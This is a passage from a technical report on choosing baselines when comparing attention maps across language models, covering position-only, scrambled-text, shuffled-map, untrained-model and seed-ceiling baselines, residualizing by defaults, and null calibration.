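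Constant maps hurt performance more when the models had to predict hidden words. Log perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5, which makes perplexity roughly three to four and a half times as high. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to the models' specialization in that task. They cite ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task and whose log perplexity rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA was much worse at predicting hidden words to begin with, which also left less room for its predictions to get worse.

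In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama-style causal language model with fixed random attention maps from the start. It matched a normal model at adding numbers, checking whether parentheses balance and classifying reviews. However, its accuracy at looking up the value paired with a given key was 11%, compared with 100% for the normal model. Its log perplexity on Wikipedia text was also worse, at 3.73 compared with 2.78.

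Dong and colleagues also trained a model in which only the query and key matrices kept their random starting values. Its attention still varied with the text, because the vectors entering those matrices did. It reached 97% on the lookup task and a log perplexity of 3.07. Constant maps therefore perform worse mostly because they do not vary with the text, and much less because they lack trained query and key matrices.

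A constant map can also come from a single fixed input instead of an average. *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) describes language models that compute their queries and keys from one fixed input, either random vectors or a 2,048-token passage of web text, and apply the resulting maps to every text. Maps from one passage are unsuitable as a position-only baseline because they also reflect where the commas and rare words are in that passage.

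Li and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads. Halfway through training, they replaced the heads whose maps varied least between texts and kept normal attention in most heads.

| model | share of heads replaced | when | increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 25% | halfway through training | 0.8% |
| 124 million parameters | 50% | halfway through training | 2.5% |
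| 124 million parameters | 25% | after training | 8.2% |
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | halfway through training | 0.5% |
| 1 billion parameters | 50% | halfway through training | 2.0% |

Replacing 10% of the heads in Qwen3-4B without further training lowered its average accuracy on five tasks by 0.37 percentage points.

The rest of the model could adapt during continued training, so the small losses afterward don't prove that the replaced heads were nearly position-only. With up to 25% of the heads replaced, even random preferences for positions and distances did only slightly worse than the averages. The 8.2% loss after training is better evidence about the original maps and suggests that many of these heads did respond to the text.

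The replaced heads were mostly in early layers, and their attention was unusually diffuse. They gave 19% of it to the most recent 64 tokens, while other heads in the same layers gave 41%. This is partly because Li and colleagues selected heads whose maps had low variance. A diffuse map consists of small weights, so its variance is small even if the weights change a lot in proportion. Dividing the variance by the map's average squared length would correct for this and give 1 − *s*, the share of the map's squared length that position can't explain.

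### Comparing different documents

Maiorca and colleagues compared 67 models, subtracting the effect of position from each per-token profile before correlating it with others. To check the subtraction, they compared each model's profile of one document with the other models' average profile of a different document. The agreement was 0.0155, or 0.0139 between two individual models. A general trend left after the subtraction, such as more attention to the start of every document, would have made profiles of different documents correlate.

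This control can't show how much position contributed before the subtraction. Suppose position explains a share *t* of the variance in every profile's ranks, with the same trend in all models and documents. Suppose also that the rest correlates at 0.761 between two models on the same document, as in the study, and at zero on different documents. We would then expect these correlations:

| | same document | different documents |
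|---|---|---|
| before subtracting position | *t* + 0.761(1 − *t*) | *t* |
| after subtracting position | 0.761 | 0 |

If *t* is 0.1, the correlation on the same document is 0.78 before the subtraction, and if *t* is 0.9, it is 0.98. The two cases look identical after the subtraction, so the figure of 0.0155 is compatible with position having contributed almost nothing or almost everything to the original correlation. Running the different-document comparison on the profiles *before* the subtraction would distinguish these cases, because it would estimate *t*.

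### Moving parts of the text

Moving a piece of text shows whether attention stays with the position or follows the words. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B a prompt with 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one of the people. They divided the prompt into blocks, measured how much attention the last token gave to each, then swapped two blocks and measured again.

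A head's positional score is the cosine similarity between the attention at the two positions before and after the swap. Its symbolic score is the same comparison for the two pieces of text, following each to its new position. Suppose two blocks receive average weights of 0.03 and 0.01. If the positions keep these weights after the swap, the positional score is 1. The symbolic score is still 0.6, because cosine similarity is high even for unrelated positive numbers. A head with uniform attention scores 1 on both. Urrutia and colleagues proved that only nearly uniform attention can be close to both positional and symbolic behavior at once.

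In Gemma, heads in early layers tended to be positional and those in late layers symbolic. Flat attention can't explain this pattern, because heads with a high score on one measure tended to have a low score on the other. The scores also depended on the question. Symbolic behavior predominated when the answer was in the first block, and behavior became more positional as the answer moved toward the end.

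In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) tracked the positional and symbolic scores during the training of a small model with one head per layer. Both scores started high because attention was almost uniform, and they diverged as the model learned its tasks. A high positional score is therefore evidence of a positional default only when the symbolic score is low.

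These results suggest computing position-only baselines separately for each layer. A baseline averaged over all layers would probably be too low for early layers and too high for late ones. In the early layers, agreement due to position would then look like a shared response to the text.

### Scrambling the whole text

Scrambling a text removes its grammar and most of its meaning, so any agreement between models' attention maps that remains must have another source. Maiorca and colleagues compared agreement on real and scrambled text within groups of models that share a tokenizer. In the Pythia group, agreement was 0.828 on real text, 0.720 on text with shuffled words and 0.597 on random tokens. Agreement on text with shuffled characters fell between the last two values.

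Maiorca and colleagues warn that the texts differ in length, because the 2,048-token limit covers fewer characters in scrambled text. They therefore treat the sizes of the gaps below shuffled words as provisional, but they consider it safe to say that agreement is higher on real text than on shuffled words.

Shuffling the words removed only 13% of the agreement on real text. Most of the agreement in this group therefore doesn't require normal word order. But it would be wrong to attribute all of the surviving 0.720 to defaults, because both models still read the same words in the same shuffled order. They can agree for several reasons:

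- Both may give extra attention to punctuation or rare words, which are defaults.
- Both may respond to what a word means on its own. A name or a technical term is informative even out of order.
- Both may have induction heads. A shuffled document still contains its repeated words, so these heads still have something to match.

Random tokens mostly remove the last of these. If we draw 2,048 tokens at random from a vocabulary of about 50,000, roughly the size of Pythia's, only about 4% appear more than once. But the models can still respond to each token's identity. The Pythia models also share their architecture and training data, so they may have learned the same quirks about particular tokens. For these reasons, 0.597 is probably too high a floor for unrelated models.

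Maiorca and colleagues ran a roughly comparable test on unrelated models. They generated 150 documents with little linguistic structure, each consisting of one repeated sentence, random DNA letters or rows of random symbols. Across all 67 models, agreement between two models was 0.409 on these documents, compared with 0.761 on natural text. Agreement between a model and the consensus of the others was 0.611, compared with 0.867. The documents still contain some patterns; a repeated sentence, for example, has grammar and gives induction heads a perfect match. But the results show that models from different developers can agree substantially on text that has little to interpret.

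A better test would give the two models different shuffles of the same words. Comparing the profiles position by position would then measure agreement due to position, while comparing them word by word would measure agreement due to the words themselves, including their frequency. Shared word order could not raise the agreement in either comparison.

### How scrambling changes the defaults

Scrambled text is a fair baseline only if the defaults are about as strong in it as in ordinary text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports sink rates for three kinds of input, using the usual threshold of 0.3.

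| model | ordinary text | random tokens | one token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

Most of the attention sink remains when the input is random tokens, so random tokens are a reasonable baseline for whole attention maps, although they would understate the sink's contribution in Mistral.

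A text that repeats one token is unsuitable as a baseline because it removes the sink in some models but not in others. Llama and Mistral have no separate vector for each position, so their hidden states are identical at every position in such a text. Each token looks like a first token, and attention spreads over all of them. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the neurons that mark the first token also respond strongly to repeated ones. GPT-2 adds a different vector at each position, so its first token remains distinct from the others.

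Very short repeated texts can appear to have a sink when there is none. Kiya and colleagues tested repeated tokens at lengths from 16 to 256 and found clearly lower sink rates than in texts with a distinct first token, except at 16 tokens with a threshold of 0.2. At that length, even a head that spreads its attention evenly passes the threshold, because it gives the first token 21% of its attention on average.

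Scrambling letters can also change local attention. *Word Form Matters* (2025) measured how much attention the last piece of a word gives to all the pieces of that word, including itself. This attention increased with the degree of scrambling in every layer of three models. The researchers interpret the increase as greater reliance on word form. But tokenizers usually split a scrambled word into more pieces, so the measure adds up more weights, and ordinary previous-token and local-window attention would produce some of the increase. A baseline from scrambled letters may therefore contain more attention within words than real text does.

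Shuffling whole words instead of tokens avoids this problem because it keeps each word's pieces together and in order, which matters for heads that join the pieces of split words. Models trained on shuffled text still show a preference for neighboring tokens. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) examined models trained on sentences with their words in random order and recorded, for each head, the distance to the token that received the most attention. A model trained on shuffled words was more likely to attend to adjacent tokens than a model with no information about position, even in its first layer. Previous-token attention on shuffled text is therefore not evidence that a model has recovered the original order.

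### Shuffling the maps

We can also rearrange one model's attention map without changing the text. This takes less compute because the model doesn't have to run again, and it lets us choose which defaults to keep.

The simplest method is to put the weights in each row in random order. If the two rows are *u* and *v*, with *n* permitted tokens, the expected cosine after shuffling one of them is

$$\frac{1}{n\,\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

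because each weight in one row meets an average weight of 1/*n* in the other. This baseline accounts for how flat the rows are and nothing else. In the earlier example of two rows that share only a sink with 0.6 of the attention, *n* is 21 and each squared length is 0.376, so the baseline is 0.13. The real cosine is 0.96. Someone who used this baseline would see a large amount of remaining agreement, all of which comes from the sink.

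Shifting the map is a better way to account for position. To shift by *k* tokens, we move the weight in cell (*i*, *j*) to cell (*i* + *k*, *j* + *k*) and compare only the rows that have received weights. This preserves the distances between tokens, and therefore previous-token and local-window attention, but the attention that fell on a comma or a name now falls on an unrelated word. A plain shift would also move the sink to token *k* + 1, so we keep the first column's weights in the first column. In the example, the baseline would then be at least 0.96, which correctly leaves no agreement beyond the sink. Averaging over many values of *k* reduces the risk that commas land on other commas.

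We can build a baseline that keeps the effects of punctuation and frequency by swapping weights only between tokens of the same class, such as two commas or two words that are about equally common. This works best on per-token profiles. In the earlier example, two models share only a preference for the rarer half of the words, and their profiles have a correlation of 0.75. Shuffling one profile completely would give a baseline of zero, so the whole correlation would look like remaining agreement. Shuffling it separately within each half gives a baseline of about 0.75, which accounts for all of the correlation. If the profiles still contain a trend with position, the swaps should also stay within a short stretch of text.

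The table shows what each method does to the defaults in a whole map.

| change to the map | first-token sink | previous-token and local-window attention | attention to punctuation | preference by word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| put each row's weights in random order | destroys | destroys | destroys | destroys |
| shift all weights along the text | moves it to another token | keeps | destroys | destroys |
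| shift all weights except the first column | keeps | keeps | destroys | destroys |
| swap tokens in the same punctuation class | keeps, if the first token stays in place | destroys, unless the nearest tokens stay in place | keeps | destroys |
| swap tokens of similar frequency | keeps, if the first token stays in place | destroys, unless the nearest tokens stay in place | keeps, if punctuation marks swap only with their own kind | keeps |

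All of these methods keep the flatness of each row. They also allow tests of whether an observed score could be due to chance.

Changing the text comes closer than any rearrangement of a whole map to keeping every default while removing all of the response to meaning. We could replace each word with a random word of similar frequency and the same number of tokens, leave the punctuation in place, and then run model A on the original text and model B on the altered one. The two texts would share their length, punctuation and pattern of common and rare words, but very little meaning, so agreement between the maps would come almost entirely from the defaults.

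The width of the frequency classes matters for both swapping and replacement. If the classes are too wide, the baseline loses some of the preference for rare words, and we would count that preference as remaining agreement. Classes that are too narrow leave very common words with few possible partners, so "the" would often trade places with another "the", and the baseline would keep part of the response to that particular word.

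## Baselines from untrained and retrained models

Models with random weights have learned nothing, so any similarity between them comes from their design or from how we score it. Retrained copies of one model are the opposite reference, because they differ only in random seed. The untrained baseline depends heavily on the score. Two untrained models can look more alike than two trained ones by cosine similarity, but they score close to chance when tested on whether their maps identify a text.

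### Attention before training

The following calculation, done for this report, uses starting weights like those of GPT-2 small. Each token's vector has 768 entries, each query and key has 64, and every weight is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02.

1. The model normalizes each token's vector before the attention layer, so its entries have a variance of about 1.
2. Each entry of a query is a sum of 768 products of an entry and a weight. Its variance is 768 × 0.02² = 0.307, and the same holds for keys.
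3. The dot product of a query and a key adds 64 products, each with a variance of 0.307² = 0.094. Dividing by √64 divides the variance of the sum by 64, so the scaled score also has a variance of 0.094.
4. A typical score is then about 0.31 above or below zero. After exponentiating, most weights in a row are between 0.74 and 1.36 times the middle one, so attention is nearly uniform.

If *v* is the variance of the scores, the expected cosine between the same long row in two untrained models is

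$$\cos \approx \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}[e^{s}]\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}[e^{2s}]} = \frac{e^{v}}{e^{2v}} = e^{-v}, \qquad v = (d\sigma^2)^2,$$

where *d* is the number of entries in a token's vector and σ is the standard deviation of the weights. For *v* = 0.094, this is 0.91. Over a whole fifty-token map it is about 0.94, because short rows can't differ much, and averaging a layer's 12 heads raises it to 0.99.

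Trained models often score below the untrained baseline. When Zhao and colleagues matched Qwen2-72B's heads with those of a small Llama model, even the best matches averaged only 0.568. Training makes attention selective, and selective heads can differ more than flat ones. A trained pair that scores below the baseline may therefore still share a great deal, so subtracting the baseline from a raw cosine would be a mistake.

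The baseline also depends on the size of the model and its starting weights.

| entries per token vector | standard deviation of the weights | variance of the scores | cosine in very long rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.0354 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 2,048 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 4,096 | 0.02 | 2.68 | 0.07 |

An untrained model may not have flat attention. In a wide model with these settings, each row of the attention map is uneven before training, although the average over many random models is uniform. An untrained baseline should use the same architecture and starting weights as the models being compared.

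### Position bias without training

Untrained models also share a strong effect of position. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) finds positional information in a randomly initialized model that has no position signal at its input. Averaging can produce this. With uniform attention, token *i* receives the mean of *i* value vectors, which has about 1/*i* of the variance of a single vector if the vectors are unrelated. Later tokens therefore receive smaller updates, so a baseline model without a position signal is still affected by position.

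The effect grows when attention passes through several layers. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculates how much each part of a text influences the last token in an untrained causal model. If every layer applies uniform attention and nothing bypasses it, the influence of a token at relative position *x* (0 for the start of the text, 1 for the end) after *H* layers is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}.$$

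For one layer, this equals 1 everywhere. With more layers it rises steeply toward the start, because information from an early token can reach the end through many more intermediate tokens. Adding up the formula over parts of the text gives these shares:

| attention layers | influence from the first tenth of the text | influence from the middle tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 33% | 7% |
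| 3 | 60% | 2% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.6% |

These figures also apply to the order-level maps that Liang and colleagues compare. In an untrained model with uniform attention, the last row of the third-order map places 60% of its weight on the first tenth of the text, even though there is no attention sink. Two untrained models would share this pattern, so each order needs its own baseline.

Residual connections add a second peak by carrying part of the last token's own signal past every attention layer, which makes the overall curve U-shaped. Chowdhury tested this in an untrained Qwen2-0.5B with 24 layers by measuring how much a small change at each of 2,048 positions altered the final token's vector. The Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured curves was 0.99.

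Switching off rotary position embeddings, which Qwen2 uses to encode position, left the curve almost unchanged, again with a correlation of 0.99. These embeddings rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position. Random queries and keys have no preferred direction, so rotating them doesn't change how their dot products are distributed. Untrained GPT-2 models, which encode position differently, have a similar curve. ALiBi would be an exception because it penalizes distant tokens even before training.

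This geometry explains why influence builds up at the start over many layers, but a strong sink in a single head's map has to come from training. In an untrained model, the first token receives about 2% of the attention from the 50th token, whereas trained heads often give it more than half. Chowdhury also argues that the geometry is the true origin of attention sinks, which goes too far for the maps of single heads.

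The positional curve is still present after training. In a pretrained Qwen2-0.5B, its highest point was about 1,000 times its lowest, compared with about 100 times before training. Training also added sharp spikes. When the input consisted of 300-token excerpts from different documents joined together, the spikes fell where one excerpt ended and the next began. A comparison that doesn't remove the effect of position would mix the curve that existed before training with what the models learned about the text.

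Two related theories differ on what happens in very deep models. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) traces a growing bias toward early tokens to the causal mask and finds that position encodings that favor nearby tokens partly offset it. Its analysis leaves out residual connections and predicts that all influence eventually collapses onto the first token. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes these connections and finds that collapse depends on how much mixing the attention layers do in total. Chowdhury reports that the second theory's predicted curves correlate at 0.88 to 0.98 with those of pretrained models. But the strength of the residual connections was taken from trained models, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of design as cleanly as a test on random weights would.

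### Random weights and shuffled layers

Liang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize sentences from attention maps, then used altered weights to check that it wasn't picking up a flaw in the procedure. In the first control, they either randomized the weights of the four source models, whose maps they used to train the classifier, or shuffled those models' layers. They left the test model intact.

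The table gives first-order accuracy. The intact figures come from the repeat on movie reviews, while the controls use the original 1,000 sentences. Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

| test model | intact source models | random weights | shuffled layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 80.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 79.5% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 84.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 84.1% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
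| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.0% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The difference in texts hardly matters, because the intact models also did far better than the controls on the original sentences. The Qwen2 models scored lowest on those sentences, but even Qwen2-1.5B scored between 53% and 77%, depending on the order.

This control compares altered models with a normal one, so it doesn't show whether two altered models agree with each other. A second control tests this. Liang and colleagues trained the classifier on four altered copies of a single model, two with random weights and two with shuffled layers, and tested it on other altered copies and on the intact model. They did this for a Qwen2, a Gemma and a Llama model, and accuracy never exceeded 3.6%.

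That is still 36 correct sentences out of 1,000, whereas guessing would average one. Some of the excess may come from reporting the best of three training settings. Repeated words could also help distinguish sentences. These models give a word the same starting vector wherever it occurs, so its columns will look somewhat alike in any untrained model, and the positions of repeated words differ from sentence to sentence.

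Untrained models can have very similar attention maps and still score low accuracy here. Averaging hundreds of nearly flat maps gives an almost perfectly flat one, so two untrained models produce nearly the same map for every sentence. The cosine similarity between their maps would be close to 1, but the maps would hardly help identify the text.

The controls rule out the causal mask, the resizing of the maps and the classifier itself as explanations for the high accuracy of intact models, but they don't rule out learned defaults, such as attending to commas or rare words. A model with random weights lacks both these defaults and any response to meaning, so this baseline can't separate the two.

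Shuffling the layers keeps each head's trained weights, but it may not be more selective, because many learned patterns need the layers in their original order. GPT-2's sink, for example, depends on a signal that the first layer produces and later layers use. A shuffled model probably loses many of its defaults too, so its near-chance accuracy doesn't show whether the intact models' similarity comes from commas or from meaning.

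### When agreement appears during training

Following a model through training gives more information than comparing only its untrained and trained versions. Maiorca and colleagues took 28 saved versions of Pythia-410M, from its random starting weights to step 143,000, and ran each on 60 passages of at most 512 tokens. They compared each version's per-token profile with the average profile of four fully trained models from other families: two Qwen2.5 models, SmolLM2-360M and OLMo-2-1B. As in their main study, they first subtracted the effect of position.

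Agreement rose from near zero at the start of training to 0.84 at the end. The increase was nearly complete by step 8,000, less than 6% of the way through, while the model's predictions were still improving.

The near-zero agreement at the start of training is a useful check on the method. The untrained model had the same tokenizer, causal mask and conversion to characters as the final one, so if any of these created agreement by itself, it would have appeared from the beginning. The test doesn't compare two untrained models, but we would expect about zero there too once position is removed, because each set of random weights favors different tokens.

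The timing is also relevant to word frequency. Maiorca and colleagues compared Pythia's prediction error with that of a bigram model, which predicts each token from only the previous one and had an error of 2.51 bits per character. Agreement stayed near zero until Pythia's error fell below this level, and then rose.

A model can beat random guessing without using any context, just by learning which tokens are common. If knowing token frequencies were enough to produce the shared profile, agreement should have appeared at that stage, before Pythia outperformed the bigram model. It did not, which is evidence against the simplest frequency explanation.

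Heads may gradually learn to give rare words more attention, long after the model has learned how common each word is. If this happens in the same period that heads responding to grammar or meaning form, we couldn't tell the two effects apart from the agreement curve. We could separate them by measuring how well word frequency alone predicts the profile at each saved version of the model.

The threshold is also less meaningful than it seems, because the researchers fitted the bigram model on only 440 other passages. If these were also at most 512 tokens long, they contained at most about 225,000 tokens in total, which is very little for estimating how often tens of thousands of different tokens follow one another. A bigram model fitted on more text would have a lower error, and agreement might then begin to rise before Pythia surpassed it.

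The experiment covers one training run and 60 passages, and the researchers give no margin of error. It supports the conclusion that training creates the agreement, but agreement could begin at a different point in other models.

### How well retrained copies agree

The seed ceiling for per-token profiles depends on model size. Maiorca and colleagues used ten training runs of Pythia at each of five sizes and compared each run with the average of the other nine. The last column of the table gives the estimated agreement between two single runs, calculated with the earlier formula for how averaging raises a correlation.

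| parameters | one run and the average of the other nine | two single runs (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.781 | 0.65 |
| 31 million | 0.867 | 0.78 |
| 70 million | 0.914 | 0.85 |
| 160 million | 0.949 | 0.91 |
| 410 million | 0.942 | 0.90 |

For the largest size, the researchers also measured the agreement between two single runs directly. It was 0.900, which matches the estimate.

Two runs of the 14-million-parameter model agree less with each other than two large models from different laboratories do, at 0.755. Sharing an architecture and training data is therefore not enough for high agreement. Very small models may learn too little about the text to develop the same profile. The ceiling should come from models about as capable as those being compared, so Maiorca and colleagues measure their main result against the two largest sizes.

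The ceiling is different for single models and for averages. It is 0.900 for the agreement between two models (0.761) and 0.942 for the agreement with the consensus (0.867). Mixing up the two ceilings would make the models look too similar or too different.

A standard correction estimates how well two models would agree without the random differences between training runs. If $r_{AB}$ is the agreement between models A and B, and $r_{AA}$ and $r_{BB}$ are the agreements between retrained copies of each, the corrected value is

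$$\frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}}.$$

The similarity between models is 0.761 and both ceilings are 0.900, so the ratio is 0.85. This figure is only illustrative, because the ceiling comes from a single model family and most of the 67 models in the main comparison have no retrained copies. The runs also had slightly longer stretches of text available for scoring.

Defaults still affect both the ceiling and the corrected value. Retrained copies share any learned preference for punctuation or rare words, which raises their agreement just as it raises agreement between different models. The ceiling therefore measures how reproducible the whole profile is, including the part that comes from these preferences.

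### How well single heads match across seeds

Bali and colleagues looked for the same reproducibility in individual heads. They trained small models in 26 configurations, changing only the seed between copies of each. Twenty-four configurations, with 50 copies each, had 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without feed-forward networks, and used one of two training algorithms. The other two, with five copies each, were versions of GPT-2 small.

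A head's stability is its highest cosine similarity to any head in the same layer of another copy, averaged over all the other copies. In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. The last layers were more stable than the middle ones, and the dip in the middle was larger in deeper models.

The paper and its appendices include no untrained, shuffled or position-only baseline, so it's hard to say how much of the 0.70 reflects anything the copies learned. With the floor of 0.64 for random fifty-token maps and the spread of 0.05 assumed earlier, the best of eight would average 0.71, slightly above the measured 0.70.

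The untrained copies would probably score even higher. Bali and colleagues report using 512 entries per token vector and a standard deviation of 0.0354. With these settings, the calculation above gives two untrained heads a cosine of roughly 0.77 over a fifty-token map, before any search for the best match. It gives about 0.88 for five tokens, so the scores of untrained heads would fall as prompts get longer, as the measured scores did.

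The fifth layer may still have learned something reproducible. Trained heads can be much more selective than random ones, and unrelated selective heads can score far below 0.64. In that case, a score of 0.70 would be well above the correct baseline. The result is compatible with substantial agreement or almost none, and only a baseline computed from the trained heads themselves could distinguish the two.

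The similarity expected between random attention rows can't explain the near-perfect match in the first layer, but default patterns such as flat attention or a sink might. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within the same copy of the model and found that those in early and late layers resembled one another more than those in the middle. If all eight heads in a layer have nearly the same map, each will have a close match in any other copy whose heads follow the same pattern. High stability then shows that the layer reliably develops this pattern, but not that each head has its own counterpart.

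In the eight-layer model described above, layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable (correlation −0.84). The same arithmetic may partly explain this. Doubling the query weights doubles every attention score and quadruples the scores' variance. If that variance starts at 0.41, the expected cosine between unrelated heads in long rows drops from 0.66 to 0.19. Larger weights would therefore lower the stability score even if the text-driven similarity between copies did not fall.

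The other factor is weight decay, which keeps weights small during training. Training with AdamW, which applies weight decay more effectively, raised stability considerably in the deeper models and hardly changed how well they predicted text. The copies may have converged on more similar heads, but smaller weights also make attention flatter, and flatter maps have a higher cosine similarity whether or not the heads are related.

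The researchers also removed heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. In later layers, removing unstable heads tended to do more damage than removing stable ones, though the correlations were small and noisy. Sinks could partly explain this, since a head that mostly attends to the first token is easy to match and often unimportant.

Two more tests would make the head scores much easier to interpret. The first would run the same matching on the copies' starting weights, which requires no training. The second would keep the trained heads but compare one copy's map of a prompt with another copy's map of a *different* prompt of the same length. If the fifth layer still scored close to 0.70 in the second test, most of its apparent stability would come from attention patterns that don't depend on the text.

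## Measuring the agreement that remains

Once we know which defaults to expect, we can predict each model's attention from them, subtract the prediction and compare what is left. Statisticians call this residualizing. Maiorca and colleagues do it for position only. A fuller procedure would go as follows:

1. Align the maps. Run both models on the same texts, each in the input format it had in training, and convert the maps to words.
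2. Choose what to compare: single heads, averaged maps or per-token profiles, and either the sizes of the weights or their order.
3. Fit a formula that predicts each model's weights from distance, position, punctuation and word frequency, using other texts.
4. Subtract the predictions and correlate the two models' residuals.
5. Re-pair the texts at random many times to see how high the score gets by chance.
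6. Place the score between the floor and the seed ceiling.
7. Repeat the subtraction with grammar and meaning taken into account first, because they overlap with the defaults.

### A formula for the defaults

Logarithms make the defaults easier to subtract. An attention weight is the exponential of a score divided by the row's total, so its logarithm is the score minus a constant for the row. If a model adds a fixed amount to the score of every comma, the commas' log weights rise by that amount relative to the rest of the row, whatever the text says. We can therefore write each log weight as a sum:

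$$\log a_{ij} = \mu_i + \rho(i-j) + \alpha(j) + \beta\,[j=1] + \pi_{c(j)} + \varphi(\log f_j) + e_{ij}.$$

- $\mu_i$ is a constant for row *i*.
- $\rho(i-j)$ depends on distance and captures previous-token and local-window attention.
- $\alpha(j)$ is a smooth curve for absolute position.
- $\beta$ applies only to the first token, because a smooth curve would miss a sharp sink.
- $\pi_{c(j)}$ depends on the punctuation class, such as comma, period or ordinary word.
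- $\varphi(\log f_j)$ depends on how common the word is in a large collection of text.
- $e_{ij}$ is the residual, which the defaults don't predict.

Within a row, a word that is one step farther away is also one position earlier, so a steady decline could be assigned to either $\rho$ or $\alpha$. This doesn't affect the residuals, but it means we can't interpret the two curves separately. The frequency term should allow for steps or bends, because a straight line would mostly miss a preference for only the rarest tenth of words and leave it in the residuals.

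We fit the formula separately for each model, and preferably for each head or layer, on texts other than the ones we compare. If we fitted it on a single text, a flexible $\alpha(j)$ would absorb all the attention each word receives, including any that depends on its meaning, and leave hardly any agreement between per-token profiles.

The row constant doesn't carry over to a new text, so we subtract each row's mean residual instead. This also solves a problem with start markers. In an earlier example, two models gave the same weights to ten words, but their cosine was only 0.21 because one model's sink was on the first word and the other's was on a marker that the alignment deleted. With log weights, $\beta$ removes the sink on the first word. Deleting the marker and rescaling the row multiplies all the other weights by the same factor, which the row constant absorbs. The two models then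 have identical residuals on the ten words.

Consider again the five-token text in which two models both give extra attention to a name. The last rows of their maps are 0.50, 0.05, 0.20, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.55, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05. Suppose that both models average 0.55, 0.08, 0.09, 0.20, 0.08 at these positions. If we subtract the logarithms of the averages and then each row's mean, we get these residuals:

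| | first token | second token | name | fourth token | fifth token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| model A | −0.05 | −0.42 | 0.85 | 0.05 | −0.42 |
| model B | 0.09 | −0.38 | 0.88 | −0.20 | −0.38 |

Their correlation is 0.96. The shared attention to the name raised the raw cosine by less than 0.02 over what position alone produced, but it is the largest value in both rows of residuals.

Logarithms also magnify differences between tiny weights. A change from 0.0001 to 0.0002 counts as much as one from 0.1 to 0.2, although the first hardly affects the model's output. Adding a small constant such as 0.001 to every weight before taking logarithms limits this effect, and it's worth checking that the result doesn't depend much on the constant.

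### Why residuals need their own floor

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, apply the same idea to hidden representations. They start from a table of how similar a network's representations of each pair of inputs are. Two unrelated networks can have similar tables simply because some of the inputs resemble each other. If $K$ is a network's table and $K^0$ is the table computed from the raw inputs, they subtract the best-fitting multiple of $K^0$:

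$$K - bK^0, \qquad b = \frac{\sum_{ij} K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} (K^0_{ij})^2}.$$

They then compare what is left of the two tables. One demonstration used the first layer of an image classifier and 20 images. One pair of networks had such large random changes to their weights that they were effectively untrained. The other pair was a trained network and a version of it trained further on similar images.

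| pair of networks | similarity before subtraction | similarity after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| two random networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| trained network and its further-trained version | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Before the subtraction, the random networks looked more alike than the trained ones. The subtraction reversed that order, but the random networks still had a similarity of 0.43, even though they share nothing learned. A residual score of 0.43 therefore doesn't necessarily mean real agreement. Residuals from attention maps also need their own baseline, especially if the formula fits poorly.

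The correction also helped with a text model. Cui and colleagues trained copies of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, each on sentences in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian. They expected a copy to stay closer to the original model if its language was more like English. The rank correlation between language similarity and representation similarity was −0.36 before the correction, the opposite of what they expected, and 0.92 after it.

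The method assumes that the inputs affect the table additively, which is less plausible in deep layers. Cui and colleagues also tried subtracting the previous layer's table instead of the input table, which made it easier to tell related networks from random ones in deep layers. But they warn that this discards information from all the earlier layers. Subtracting one layer's attention map from the next would carry the same risk.

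### How high a score gets by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* offers a general way to set a floor, which its authors call null calibration. Two models process the same items, and we compute their similarity, $s_{\text{obs}}$. We then shuffle which item in one model we pair with which item in the other and compute the similarity again. After *K* shuffles, we have *K* scores that show what happens when the items don't correspond. Three numbers summarize the result:

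- The critical value τ is the score at position $\lceil 0.95(K+1)\rceil$ when we sort all *K* + 1 scores, including the real one, from lowest to highest.
- The p-value is the share of the *K* + 1 scores that are at least as high as the real one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : s^{(k)} \ge s_{\text{obs}}\}}{K+1}.$$

- The rescaled score is 0 at or below the critical value and 1 at the maximum possible similarity:

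$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\, 0\right).$$

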